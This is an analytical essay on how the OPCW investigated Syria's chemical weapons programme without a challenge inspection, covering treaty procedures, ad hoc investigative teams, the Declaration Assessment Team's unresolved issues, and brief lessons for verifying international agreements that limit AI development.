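# How the OPCW investigated Syria without a challenge inspection, and what that suggests for AI agreements

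## What can the Chemical Weapons Convention do about a suspected violation?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force in 1997. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) counted 193 member states, with only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which allows inspectors to visit any site in the other state at short notice, whether or not that state has declared it. No state has ever demanded one, not even over Syria, which joined in 2013 and whose forces went on to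 use chemical weapons. The OPCW instead investigated Syria with teams created for the purpose, one of them jointly with the United Nations. An agreement to limit AI development would also need a way to handle suspicions about undeclared sites or activities. The Syrian case offers two models, the challenge inspection, which was written into the treaty but never used, and the special teams, which the treaty's drafters had not planned.

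Under Article VIII, three organs run the OPCW (*The Organization*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, is the highest authority. When it can't reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The Executive Council oversees compliance between conferences. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members for two years by regional quota, and the Council's substantive decisions normally need two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. No member of either body has a veto. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", the Council must bring the matter to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff under a Director-General, including about 100 inspectors by Bertha's count. Its staff may not take instructions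 from any government.

### Routine inspection

Most OPCW inspections are based on what states themselves report. Within 30 days of joining, a state must submit a declaration, a formal account of its chemical weapons, its production facilities and its plans for destroying them. Each year it also declares certain chemicals and the plants that make them. Inspectors then visit the declared places and compare what they find with the declarations.

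The system for industry is based on three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with little or no peaceful use, and a state must declare production above 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 chemicals pose less risk than those in Schedule 1 but more than those in Schedule 3. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and a state must declare production above 30 metric tons a year. States also declare plants that make more than 200 metric tons a year of other organic chemicals (30 if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine), because an operator can convert such plants to weapons production fairly easily. The Secretariat inspects only a limited number of these plants.

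The weakness of routine inspections is that they cover only sites the inspected state has declared, so a government can avoid routine inspection of a site by keeping it secret. According to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW carried out some 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, all at declared sites. Bertha points to a further gap in the declaration of chemicals. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends it as one, but in practice declarations follow the Schedules. Chlorine, a common industrial chemical, is not on the Schedules, so it can be used to kill people without ever having been declared.

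### Asking for an explanation

When routine inspection cannot settle a suspicion, the mildest step a member can take is to ask the suspected state for an explanation. The first seven paragraphs of Article IX set out the rules (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The member can ask the other state directly, which then has 10 days to answer, or it can go through the Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the suspected state has 10 days to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply on, so one round takes up to 12 days. If the answer does not satisfy the member, the Council can seek more information and may call on the Director-General to assemble a group of experts to examine "all available information and data". The member can then request a special session of the Council and, if 60 days pass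 without a resolution, a special session of the whole Conference, provided that a third of the members support the request.

None of this gives anyone a right to enter a building. The experts work from available information, much of which comes from the suspected state. Two states may agree on an inspection between themselves, but a state with something to hide has little reason to agree.

Members have argued over whether they must go through these steps before demanding a challenge inspection. Greengarden, then a law student who thought the United States should have requested one in Syria in 2018, sets out both readings. China, Iran and Russia have held that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union points to the wording, which says states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to consult, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection.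 It also notes that negotiators replaced an earlier "shall" with "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading is more convincing, because a duty to exhaust consultation would give a suspected state weeks of warning, and paragraph 8 grants the right to an inspection "anywhere without delay".

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Paragraphs 8 to 25 of Article IX and Part X of the Verification Annex, the treaty's technical rulebook, set out the procedure for a challenge inspection. Part X is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

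A challenge inspection begins with a request sent to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The requesting state must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the observer it proposes to send. It must also identify the provisions it thinks the other state has breached and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and picks a team, which may not include nationals of either state.

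The inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Only the Council can stop one, and it must do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. It can do this only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, but because the threshold is a share of all members, a requesting state that sits on the Council still counts toward the eleven. Greengarden named twelve Council members, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and backed the American-led air strikes of April 2018, so by his count the Council would not have had the votes to stop an inspection requested that spring.

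The requesting state draws a boundary around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The inspected state can accept it or propose another within 24 hours of the inspection team's arrival. Under paragraph 17 of Part X, the alternative must contain the whole of the requested area, so Syria could not have offered the much narrower boundary that Greengarden expected. It could have proposed a wider one, which would keep inspectors further from the building they came to see while the talks went on. If the two sides still disagree, the inspected state must take the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival. Talks can continue there for another 72 hours, after which the alternative boundary becomes final by default. Those two periods add up to 108 hours, which is also the inspected state's deadline for giving access inside the requested perimeter.

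The table puts these limits on one clock, assuming that the team lands after the minimum 12 hours' notice.

| Hours after notice | Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | The Director-General sends the request and the location to the inspected state |
| 12 | 0 | The team lands at the point of entry |
| 24 | 12 | The inspected state starts to record vehicles leaving the site |
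| 36 | 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts to watch the exits |
| 120 | 108 | The inspected state lets the team inside the requested perimeter |
| 204 | 192 | An inspection that began at hour 120 ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the longest lawful delay between notice and entry is 120 hours, or five days. It can be slightly longer because Part X sets no maximum notice and requires only that the team arrive in "the minimum time possible". If the requested area lies inside the boundary of a declared chemical plant, the limit with 12 hours' notice is 39 hours, because the state must have the team there within 24 hours of landing and may spend no more than three hours on the briefing and the inspection plan. The inspected state can therefore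 delay inspectors longest at undeclared sites, where other states most need the procedure.

Greengarden thought that monitoring the exits would prevent Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, from moving weapons out undetected in those five days. This looks too confident, because nobody has to record what leaves for the first 24 hours after notice, and the inspected state may keep the log itself for up to another 24. Once inspectors arrive, they can photograph traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but not people or personal passenger cars. Chemical sampling is the better safeguard, because residues are harder to remove than drums. As soon as inspectors reach the perimeter, they may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it.

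### Managed access, the observer and the report

Inspectors allowed into a site still have to negotiate the extent of their access with the inspected state. They do so under "managed access", which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may clear papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to enter only a given number or percentage of buildings, which they choose, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which would exclude chlorine.

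In return, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with national security and its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state may not use these protections to conceal a breach, but if it does, the inspectors can only record it.

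The requesting state may send an observer, who follows the team, makes recommendations to it and can call the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection. The observer sees only what the inspected state allows. The inspected state can refuse a proposed observer, but the refusal then goes into the final report.

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, and a preliminary report is due 72 hours after the team returns to its base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat not to circulate confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days and contains the facts and an assessment of how far the state cooperated. The Executive Council then decides whether the state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it finds abuse,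 it considers charging the requesting state some of the cost. A finding of violation is a matter of substance and needs the votes of 28 Council members, whereas a request can go forward with the tacit support of 11.

### Investigating alleged use

Part XI of the Verification Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, sets different rules for cases where someone is suspected of having already used a chemical weapon. The Director-General must send a team as soon as it can go safely, and must explain any delay beyond 24 hours. The team may collect munition fragments, soil, water, blood and tissue. It may also interview victims, witnesses and medical staff, read medical histories and, where appropriate, attend autopsies. The 84-hour limit on challenge inspections does not apply, so if fighting blocks access, the investigation can continue until the team can get through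 safely. The team must submit its final report within 30 days of returning. The report must establish facts about the alleged use and include any information, such as impurities in a sample, that might help identify where the weapon came from, but Part XI does not require the team to name a culprit.

Greengarden gave two reasons why an investigation of alleged use did not suit Syria, and the treaty text weakens both. He argued that the victim state has to make the request, and that a government gassing its own people will not ask to be investigated. That is true of Article X, under which a member asks for help because someone has attacked or threatened it. But under paragraph 19 of Article IX, a challenge inspection in a case of alleged use also follows Part XI, so any member could have started one. He also argued that investigators would be confined to the affected area and could not visit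 the places where a state makes or stores its weapons. But Part XI also gives them access to hospitals, refugee camps and "other locations" that they consider relevant, after consulting the inspected state. How far that access would extend in practice is unknown, because Bertha writes that by the end of 2021 no state had requested an investigation of alleged use under Article X either.

### Syria joins the Convention

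Syria had not joined the treaty when its civil war began in 2011. In July 2012 a government spokesman acknowledged that it had chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a district on the edge of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's estimate. Because Syria was still not a member, the UN Secretary-General was responsible for the investigation. He already had a team of experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization looking into earlier allegations, after Syria itself had asked for an inquiry that March. The team concluded that chemical weapons had harmed civilians "on a relatively large scale".

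President Obama threatened a military strike. Russia, Syria's ally, urged Syria to join the Convention instead, and on 14 September 2013 Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for eliminating the Syrian programme. Syria submitted its accession document the same day, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later.

On 27 September, the Executive Council turned the framework into obligations in the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria had to provide details of its agents, munitions and sites within 7 days and a full declaration within 30. It had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. The decision also gave the OPCW's staff an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". On paper, this right is stronger than a challenge inspection, because the decision includes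 no perimeter negotiation or 108-hour period and doesn't mention managed access. Any member state could name an additional site, and the Secretariat had to inspect it as soon as possible unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultation settled the matter. Bertha criticises this arrangement because it had no procedure and gave the Director-General a political veto, and she found no record that any state had used it. The Council also stated that the decision set no precedent.

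That evening the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118 (United Nations, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*, 2013). The resolution made the OPCW decision binding on Syria and added a right of access to individuals as well as sites. It also provided that if there was non-compliance, including any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. The deal's two sponsors described this clause differently. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, stressed that the resolution did not itself allow coercive measures and that violations must be "100 per cent proven". Any penalty would require another Council vote, which Russia could veto.

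Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites and, according to Greengarden, 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Syria submits initial declaration and general plan for destruction* (2013) dates the formal declaration to 23 October. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review that the OPCW commissioned, reports that some of the first inspectors in Damascus helped the authorities prepare it. By the end of October, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites, according to an OPCW statement that the International Business Times quoted. They skipped the other two for safety reasons, and Syria declared that it had abandoned both and moved their contents to sites that the inspectors did visit.

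Removing and destroying the chemicals during a war was a major logistical effort. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships carried them out of Syria. At an Italian port, crews transferred the mustard agent and a key ingredient of sarin to an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, for neutralisation on board. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with the other chemicals and the liquid waste. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, close to the deadline. Destruction of the declared chemicals took until January 2016, when a contractor in Texas disposed of 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2016).

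The word "declared" in that title matters because, as one inspector quoted by Greengarden explained, the teams had removed or destroyed everything they knew of, but what they knew came from Syria. By the spring of 2014, Syria had already amended its declaration several times, and new reports of chemical attacks were coming in. Members responded with ad hoc investigative bodies, whose mandates came from decisions about Syria rather than from the text of the treaty. The four most important are described below.

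| Body | Year | Creator | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) | 2014 | OPCW Technical Secretariat | Is Syria's declaration accurate and complete? |
| Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) | 2014 | OPCW Director-General | Did someone use toxic chemicals as weapons? |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) | 2015 | UN Security Council | Who carried out the attacks that the FFM had confirmed? |
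| Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) | 2018 (year of the decision) | Conference of the States Parties | Who carried out the attacks on which the JIM had not reported? |

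## Why did no state request a challenge inspection in Syria?

When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, the treaty had been in force for sixteen years and no member had requested a challenge inspection. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, recalls in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that some people in 1992 predicted at least three or four requests a year.

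### Accusations without requests

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention openly accused one another of violations, but none of the accusers asked for a challenge inspection. H. R. Naidu Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, was therefore too generous when he put the lack of requests down to "mutual confidence and trust" between members in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013). American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran still held "several thousand metric tons of weaponized and bulk agent", as the chemical weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001). At the treaty's first review conference, in 2003, the United States repeated the charge and also voiced concern about Sudan. Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. Cuba had also accused the United States, over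 its base at Guantánamo Bay, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts.

Tucker suggested two reasons why the United States did not request a challenge inspection of Iran. It may not have wanted to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation, or it may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, gave the same two reasons in his chapter of Thakur and Haru and added two more. An inspection that found nothing could make a guilty state look innocent, and a government might not want to damage its wider relations with the state it suspects. Both men presented these reasons as guesses, using words like "perhaps" and "seem".

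Some documentary evidence supports their guesses. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such right, so a president who used the law to refuse a retaliatory inspection would put the United States in breach. Asada also notes that during the treaty negotiations the United States strongly opposed letting the OPCW's political bodies decide, after inspectors had reported, whether a violation had occurred. He takes this as a sign that it did not want an international finding of innocence to limit its options.

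Diplomatic etiquette also discouraged requests. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought many governments would see a request without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", yet such talks could give a violator time to remove the evidence. Tatsuya Abe, whose 2017 article Greengarden cites, traced the legal dispute over whether states must consult before making a request.

Disuse also made the next request harder. Tucker warned that the longer members waited, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof others would expect. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become fairly frequent, but India objected that entering another's house should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". Britain had foreseen the difficulty in 1989, when it proposed an additional "ad hoc inspection" that a state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected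 the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors into their factories. South Africa suggested a similar technical procedure in 2000. Asada suggested that a state request an inspection of a friendly country over some minor question to make later requests easier, but no state did so.

### The case for an inspection in April 2018

On 14 April 2018, a week after the chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian government sites. They aimed 76 at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus and the rest at a chemical weapons store and an equipment store with a command post, both part of the Him Shinshar complex near Homs. The Pentagon called the strikes a "justified, legitimate and proportionate response" to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. It said they had taken out the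 "heart" of the programme, but acknowledged that Syria had probably kept some ability to attack.

Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden based his article on that question. A request must identify the site as precisely as possible, ideally with coordinates to the nearest second, and a government able to aim missiles at three buildings in Barzah could certainly have supplied those. An inspection would also have been lawful, whereas many critics thought the strikes were illegal. Bombing did not have a good record either. A year earlier, the United States had fired 59 missiles at the Shayrat air base after a sarin attack, and Syrian aircraft were taking off from it again within hours.

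Greengarden's best example was Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 and found no scheduled chemicals, but American intelligence agencies considered it part of the weapons programme. Greengarden argued that a challenge inspection was the proper way to settle such a conflict, since the United States could have sent an observer to check that the inspectors were thorough.

Knowing a building's coordinates is enough to fill in a request, but it doesn't show that inspectors would find anything inside. The strikes also served a different purpose from an inspection. The three governments wanted to punish one chemical attack and deter the next, and they acted within a week. Inspectors might have needed five days to enter the site, and their final report would have been due 30 days after the inspection. Greengarden is more persuasive about the preceding years, when the United States doubted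 Syria's declaration and had time to request an inspection.

### Testing the reasons for restraint

Greengarden discusses several "potential concerns" that might deter a government from requesting a challenge inspection, but he quotes no American official who gave any of them as the reason for not requesting one in 2018. These concerns are therefore inferences about motive, though some of the underlying risks are well documented.

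Fear of exposing intelligence sources is a weak explanation in this case. The Convention sets no standard of evidence for a request and doesn't oblige a state to reveal its sources. The 2002 workshop warned that anything a government tells the Executive Council is likely to leak, because Council members pass it on to their capitals, so it advised using press reports and other open material as far as possible. Greengarden points to the thousands of phone videos from Syria. Videos of victims cannot show what a laboratory contains, but there was also public evidence about Barzah itself. The US Treasury had described the agency that ran it as responsible for developing Syria's non-conventional weapons, and the Council had ordered twice-yearly inspections there in 2016. The inspectors would have needed more detail than that, but the American observer could have given it to them in confidence.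 By bombing Barzah, the United States also showed Syria which buildings it suspected.

The treaty's timetable gives the inspected state about five days to move material. At first, that state keeps its own log of departing vehicles, a procedure the OPCW considers "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker's proceedings. Asada cites experts who thought five days was too short to clean vessels used to make chemical agents. But a few trucks could empty a store of chlorine cylinders in that time. Even so, five days is much shorter than the five weeks that passed between the OPCW's notice to Syria and the first inspection at Barzah in 2017.

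Syria could not have narrowed the perimeter, but it could have proposed a wider one. The workshop warned that a wider perimeter would leave inspectors looking for a "needle in the haystack" unless they knew which buildings mattered, as they would have at Barzah. Greengarden suggested preparing several perimeters in advance to shorten the negotiations, which might have saved a day or two.

The fighting was dangerous and delayed inspectors elsewhere in Syria. According to John Hart in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, they did not reach the last two of Syria's 27 declared production facilities until late 2017, when the war had eased. But the three sites bombed in 2018 belonged to the government, and inspectors had already worked at one of them. At Barzah, security was mainly an excuse that Syria could use, and it had already cited security to postpone the first inspection there.

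The Council was unlikely to block the request, because that would have needed the votes of 31 of its 41 members. Greengarden overlooks that the same rule would have protected a retaliatory request from Syria, which he expected the Council to dismiss as frivolous. Syria's request would have gone ahead if eleven members opposed the dismissal, abstained or stayed away. The United States would have counted as one of the eleven, because the state facing inspection cannot vote. The US president would then have had to admit the inspectors or break the treaty. Greengarden also proposed that several allies make the request together, so that no single state would attract the retaliation. This would have spread the risk but not removed it, since Syria could have requested an inspection of each ally.

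Syria might also have refused to let the inspectors in. The workshop thought a guilty state would probably do so if the site contained obvious evidence, because refusal would harm it less than being caught. Syria's later record makes this plausible. The OPCW Executive Council's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), adopted after Assad's fall, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by his government. A refusal would have been a clear breach and given the United States a stronger public case. But Russia could have vetoed any punishment by the UN Security Council, as it and China did in February 2017 when the Council voted on sanctions over Syria's use of chemical weapons.

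The most serious concern was that inspectors would get in and find nothing. Laura Holgate, who had worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama administration, said that such a result in Syria would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". She was explaining why the OPCW hesitated to send teams after reported attacks, so her remark does not document American thinking in 2018. But what happened at Barzah suggests that the worry was reasonable. On 23 March 2018, the Director-General reported that the latest inspection there had found no scheduled chemicals and no activity inconsistent with the Convention. The United States bombed the site three weeks later. The bombing would have been harder to justify if the United States had itself demanded the inspection that produced the clean report.

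Greengarden replied that a failure to find evidence does not prove innocence, and that a state may request as many inspections as it likes. Both points are correct in law, but every clean report would have helped Syria politically. Greengarden's own theory about Barzah also makes a clean report more likely. He suspected that the centre stored chlorine, which has many uses in making medicines, and its scientists said they made medicines. Holding chlorine breaks the Convention only if someone intends it as a weapon. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* counts challenge inspections as part of the "safety net" for chemicals outside the Schedules. But an inspected state can insist on software that hides every unscheduled chemical in a sample, unless the inspectors send the sample to an outside laboratory. Greengarden noted that chlorine leaves lasting traces in wood and concrete, but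 these would show only that gas had escaped, not why it was there.

Inspectors could have looked for other signs, such as purchase records that didn't match the stated work or staff whose accounts conflicted. The workshop experts thought the most a challenge inspection could realistically find was a "whiff of cordite", and they urged governments to say so in advance. By that standard, an inspection of Barzah might have been worthwhile. It would probably have given the United States somewhat better grounds for suspicion while leaving Syria able to deny everything.

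### The power that members already had

A member could get a particular site in Syria inspected without invoking Article IX. Under paragraph 2(d) of the OPCW decision of 27 September 2013, it could name any site it believed had been part of the Syrian programme, and the Secretariat normally had to inspect it. Greengarden quotes Syria's duty to open all its sites but does not discuss this provision.

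Observers noticed the resemblance to a challenge inspection at once. *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* (2013), published on the Belgian specialist Jean Pascal Zanders's website The Trench, described the passage as strongly hinting at one without naming it. According to the article, the new procedure would avoid slow talks about managed access, and the Director-General could spare inspectors from "fool's errands". The table compares the two procedures.

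| | Challenge inspection | 2013 decision on Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Who can name a site | Any other member | Any member |
| Which sites | Any | Any said to have been involved in the chemical weapons programme |
| Who can stop it | 31 of 41 Council members, within 12 hours | The Director-General, or the parties by resolving the matter in consultations |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after arrival | "As soon as possible", with an "immediate and unfettered" right to inspect |
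| Protection of secrets on site | Managed access | No provision |
| Observer from the requesting state | Yes, if the inspected state agrees | No provision |
| Length | 84 hours unless extended | No limit |

The 2013 decision gave inspectors stronger access than a challenge inspection would have. A challenge inspection, however, offered an observer and fixed deadlines, and the Director-General could not veto it. It would also have publicly tested Syria's cooperation, but the 2013 decision had its own remedy for obstruction. If the Director-General reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider taking the matter to the Security Council.

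There is no public record of a state using paragraph 2(d), but a government could have given the Secretariat the name of a site in confidence. In November 2016, the Council instead voted for additional inspections at "selected sites and facilities of concern", including Barzah (OPCW 2016). If those sites fell under paragraph 2(d), a single member could have asked for the inspections without a vote. Members may have preferred a collective decision because it carried more political weight, or because the Director-General could not overrule it.

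The provision was still in force at the time of the 2018 air strikes. In September 2025, the OPCW (2025) still treated the 2013 decision as in force, and it still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. Inspectors already had rights of access in Syria, but the government was unwilling to honour them, and a challenge inspection would have depended on the same government.

The Council's statement that the decision set no precedent was a late addition. The draft that The Trench published on the day of the vote did not contain it.

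### Why members did not use Part XI

The Convention's rules for investigating alleged use also went unused. Greengarden inferred that the Secretariat sent the Fact-Finding Mission to Douma in April 2018 to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation of itself. This cannot be the whole explanation, because any other member could have requested an investigation through Article IX. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) also describes this right.

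But that route was a form of challenge inspection, so some government would have had to accuse Syria formally and risk retaliation or an inconclusive result. The Director-General could create the Fact-Finding Mission without a formal accusation, which probably made it easier for members to accept. This too is an inference from how the procedures work, and no government is known to have given it as a reason.

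According to Hart's broader explanation, the treaty's negotiators meant members to use challenge inspections and Part XI rather than improvised teams, but did not foresee a state joining during a civil war. They assumed that a government would control the territory it had to give inspectors access to. In Syria, many of the reported attacks took place in areas held by the government's opponents, where it could not guarantee the inspectors' safety or escort them to the site. The negotiators also did not foresee that Russia and the United States would arrange a country's accession, or that the Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council would then jointly supervise special procedures for years.

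The number of attacks was another difficulty. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war. Under Part XI, members would have had to make repeated formal requests as new allegations came in. The Fact-Finding Mission had a standing mandate for the whole country, so it could take up a new allegation without a state's request.

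## How did the OPCW test whether Syria's declaration was complete?

Because the OPCW's work in Syria relied on Syria's own declaration, the Technical Secretariat set up the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) in 2014 to resolve the gaps and inconsistencies its staff had noticed. In June 2025, six months after Assad's government fell, the Secretariat passed this work to a new Office of Special Missions (OSM). By then Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, and the OPCW still did not accept it as accurate and complete.

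### The team's authority

The Convention already made the Secretariat responsible for checking declarations, so it could create the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) itself. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Director-General's monthly report for May, still names the Executive Council's decision of 27 September 2013 and Security Council resolution 2118 as the legal framework. The Executive Council adopted another decision on the declaration in March 2016, and the Director-General's monthly reports have covered its implementation.

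The DAT could tell Syria that an entry was wrong, but only Syria could amend the declaration. The Director-General reminded Council members of this in a November 2025 letter.

When the team found a discrepancy that Syria could not clear up, the Secretariat recorded it as a numbered outstanding issue. An outstanding issue was not a finding that Syria had broken the treaty. *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, acknowledges that oversight or poor record-keeping might explain some of the omissions.

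### How a round of consultations worked

The DAT worked in rounds. Before each one, the Secretariat sent written questions and asked for documents. The team then travelled to Damascus to meet the Syrian National Authority, the government office responsible for dealings with the OPCW. The team also interviewed people who had worked in the programme, visited sites and took samples. The Secretariat closed an issue if Syria's answer satisfied it, sometimes after Syria had amended the declaration. If a visit or a sample raised a new doubt, the Secretariat opened another issue.

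One example is the 23rd round, in 2020, which Caitríona McLeish described in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of that year. The Secretariat planned to start on 15 March but postponed all missions because of Covid-19. In the meantime, Syria sent further information on eight issues and made two amendments to its declaration. The team visited Damascus from 22 September to 3 October, discussed every open issue with Syrian officials, and collected samples to replace some taken on an earlier visit. As a result, the Secretariat closed three issues, leaving 19, and reported the outcome to the Executive Council that month.

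Laboratory work added months to the process. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the monthly report for October 2025, describes one sample that the OSM took in Syria that August. It reached the OPCW's own laboratory in September and, in October, two designated laboratories, which are outside institutions approved by the OPCW. The Secretariat gave Syria a summary of the August sampling results on 8 January 2026. The government cooperated throughout, so a gap of more than four months between sample and result seems normal. Under Assad, each result then led to another exchange of questions and answers.

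### The plant that Syria declared as never used

One of the 19 issues still open at the end of 2020 concerned a production facility that Syria said in its declaration had never produced chemical weapons. The DAT reviewed all the information and material it had gathered since 2014. McLeish reports that the review suggested that "production and/or weaponisation of chemical warfare nerve agents took place" there. Weaponisation means putting the agent into munitions.

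The published reports do not name the site. al-bab suggests two candidates, both from a *Foreign Policy* article by Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential DAT report. One was Hafir 1, an underground facility on the outskirts of Damascus. Inspectors found sarin there in the equipment for mixing the agent and pouring it into ballistic missiles, and in two mobile filling units parked above ground. They also found traces of chemicals used to make VX, a deadlier nerve agent, which Syria had not at first acknowledged using at the site.

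The other candidate was al-Sayed, an underground facility about 25 miles west of Homs. Syria said it had planned to mix sarin and fill munitions there but had never finished the project. Al-Sayed fits the issue better because Syria could declare an unfinished plant as never used, whereas the dispute at Hafir 1 seems to have been about which agents Syria had handled. This is an inference from the two descriptions, and the OPCW has not confirmed it.

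Soil samples from al-Sayed contained traces of sarin's main ingredients. Over the following months Syrian officials gave three explanations. They first said that sanctions had forced them to equip the plant with items from other facilities, and that these items must have been contaminated. They also said that trucks moving equipment away from opposition fighters might have carried traces on their tyres. When neither explanation convinced the inspectors, the officials said that a top-secret experiment a decade earlier had tried to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, but had failed and caused a large spill. They could not produce any original documents about the experiment.

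The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible. The third also damaged Syria's case, because Syria's original account had been wrong or incomplete whether or not this explanation was true. If it was false, officials had invented an experiment to explain away a laboratory result. If it was true, Syria had handled two nerve agents at a site it described as an unfinished project, and had mentioned this only after the samples came back.

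The Secretariat asked Syria to declare the "exact types and quantities" of the agents it had produced or put into weapons at the disputed facility. Sampling could not establish the quantities. A trace in soil or on a pipe shows that a chemical was present, but the residue from ten kilograms of sarin may look much like the residue from ten tonnes. The Secretariat needed production records or honest witnesses, and it depended on the Syrian government for both. Syria continued to deny that it had used the facility for production.

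That request and denial are the last detailed public positions on the issue. The OPCW (2024) reported that by September 2024 the Secretariat had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, but destroying a plant does not establish what it once made. The new government declared another production facility in June 2026. It is probably a different site from the disputed plant, which Syria had already declared.

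### Accounting for 2,000 bombs

A second issue concerned casings for chemical bombs and shells. Syria accepted that it had once held at least 2,000 that it could no longer show to inspectors. It said it had converted them to conventional weapons and had since used or destroyed them all. Al-bab reports that the inspectors doubted this because the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort and expense.

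| | Syria's account | The inspectors' position |
|---|---|---|
| Casings once held | 2,000 or more | 2,000 or more |
| Converted to conventional weapons | All | Doubtful |
| Later used or destroyed | All | Not confirmed |
| Still in existence | None | Unknown, possibly many |

Syria and the inspectors agreed on how many bomb casings there had been but disagreed about what had happened to them. Syria's account was difficult to check because a bomb that has exploded or been scrapped leaves little to count. The inspectors could look for conversion orders, workshop records and fragments, or judge whether the account was plausible, and they did not think it was.

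Physical evidence also disappeared. Syria had agreed to keep the remains of some destroyed chemical munitions and production equipment for further investigation, but inspectors found them missing on one visit. A military official later told them that he had sent the remains to a local smelting company, which had melted them down. It is unclear whether the remains included any of the 2,000 casings. Inspectors cannot take a useful sample from melted steel, so they could no longer find out what those items had contained.

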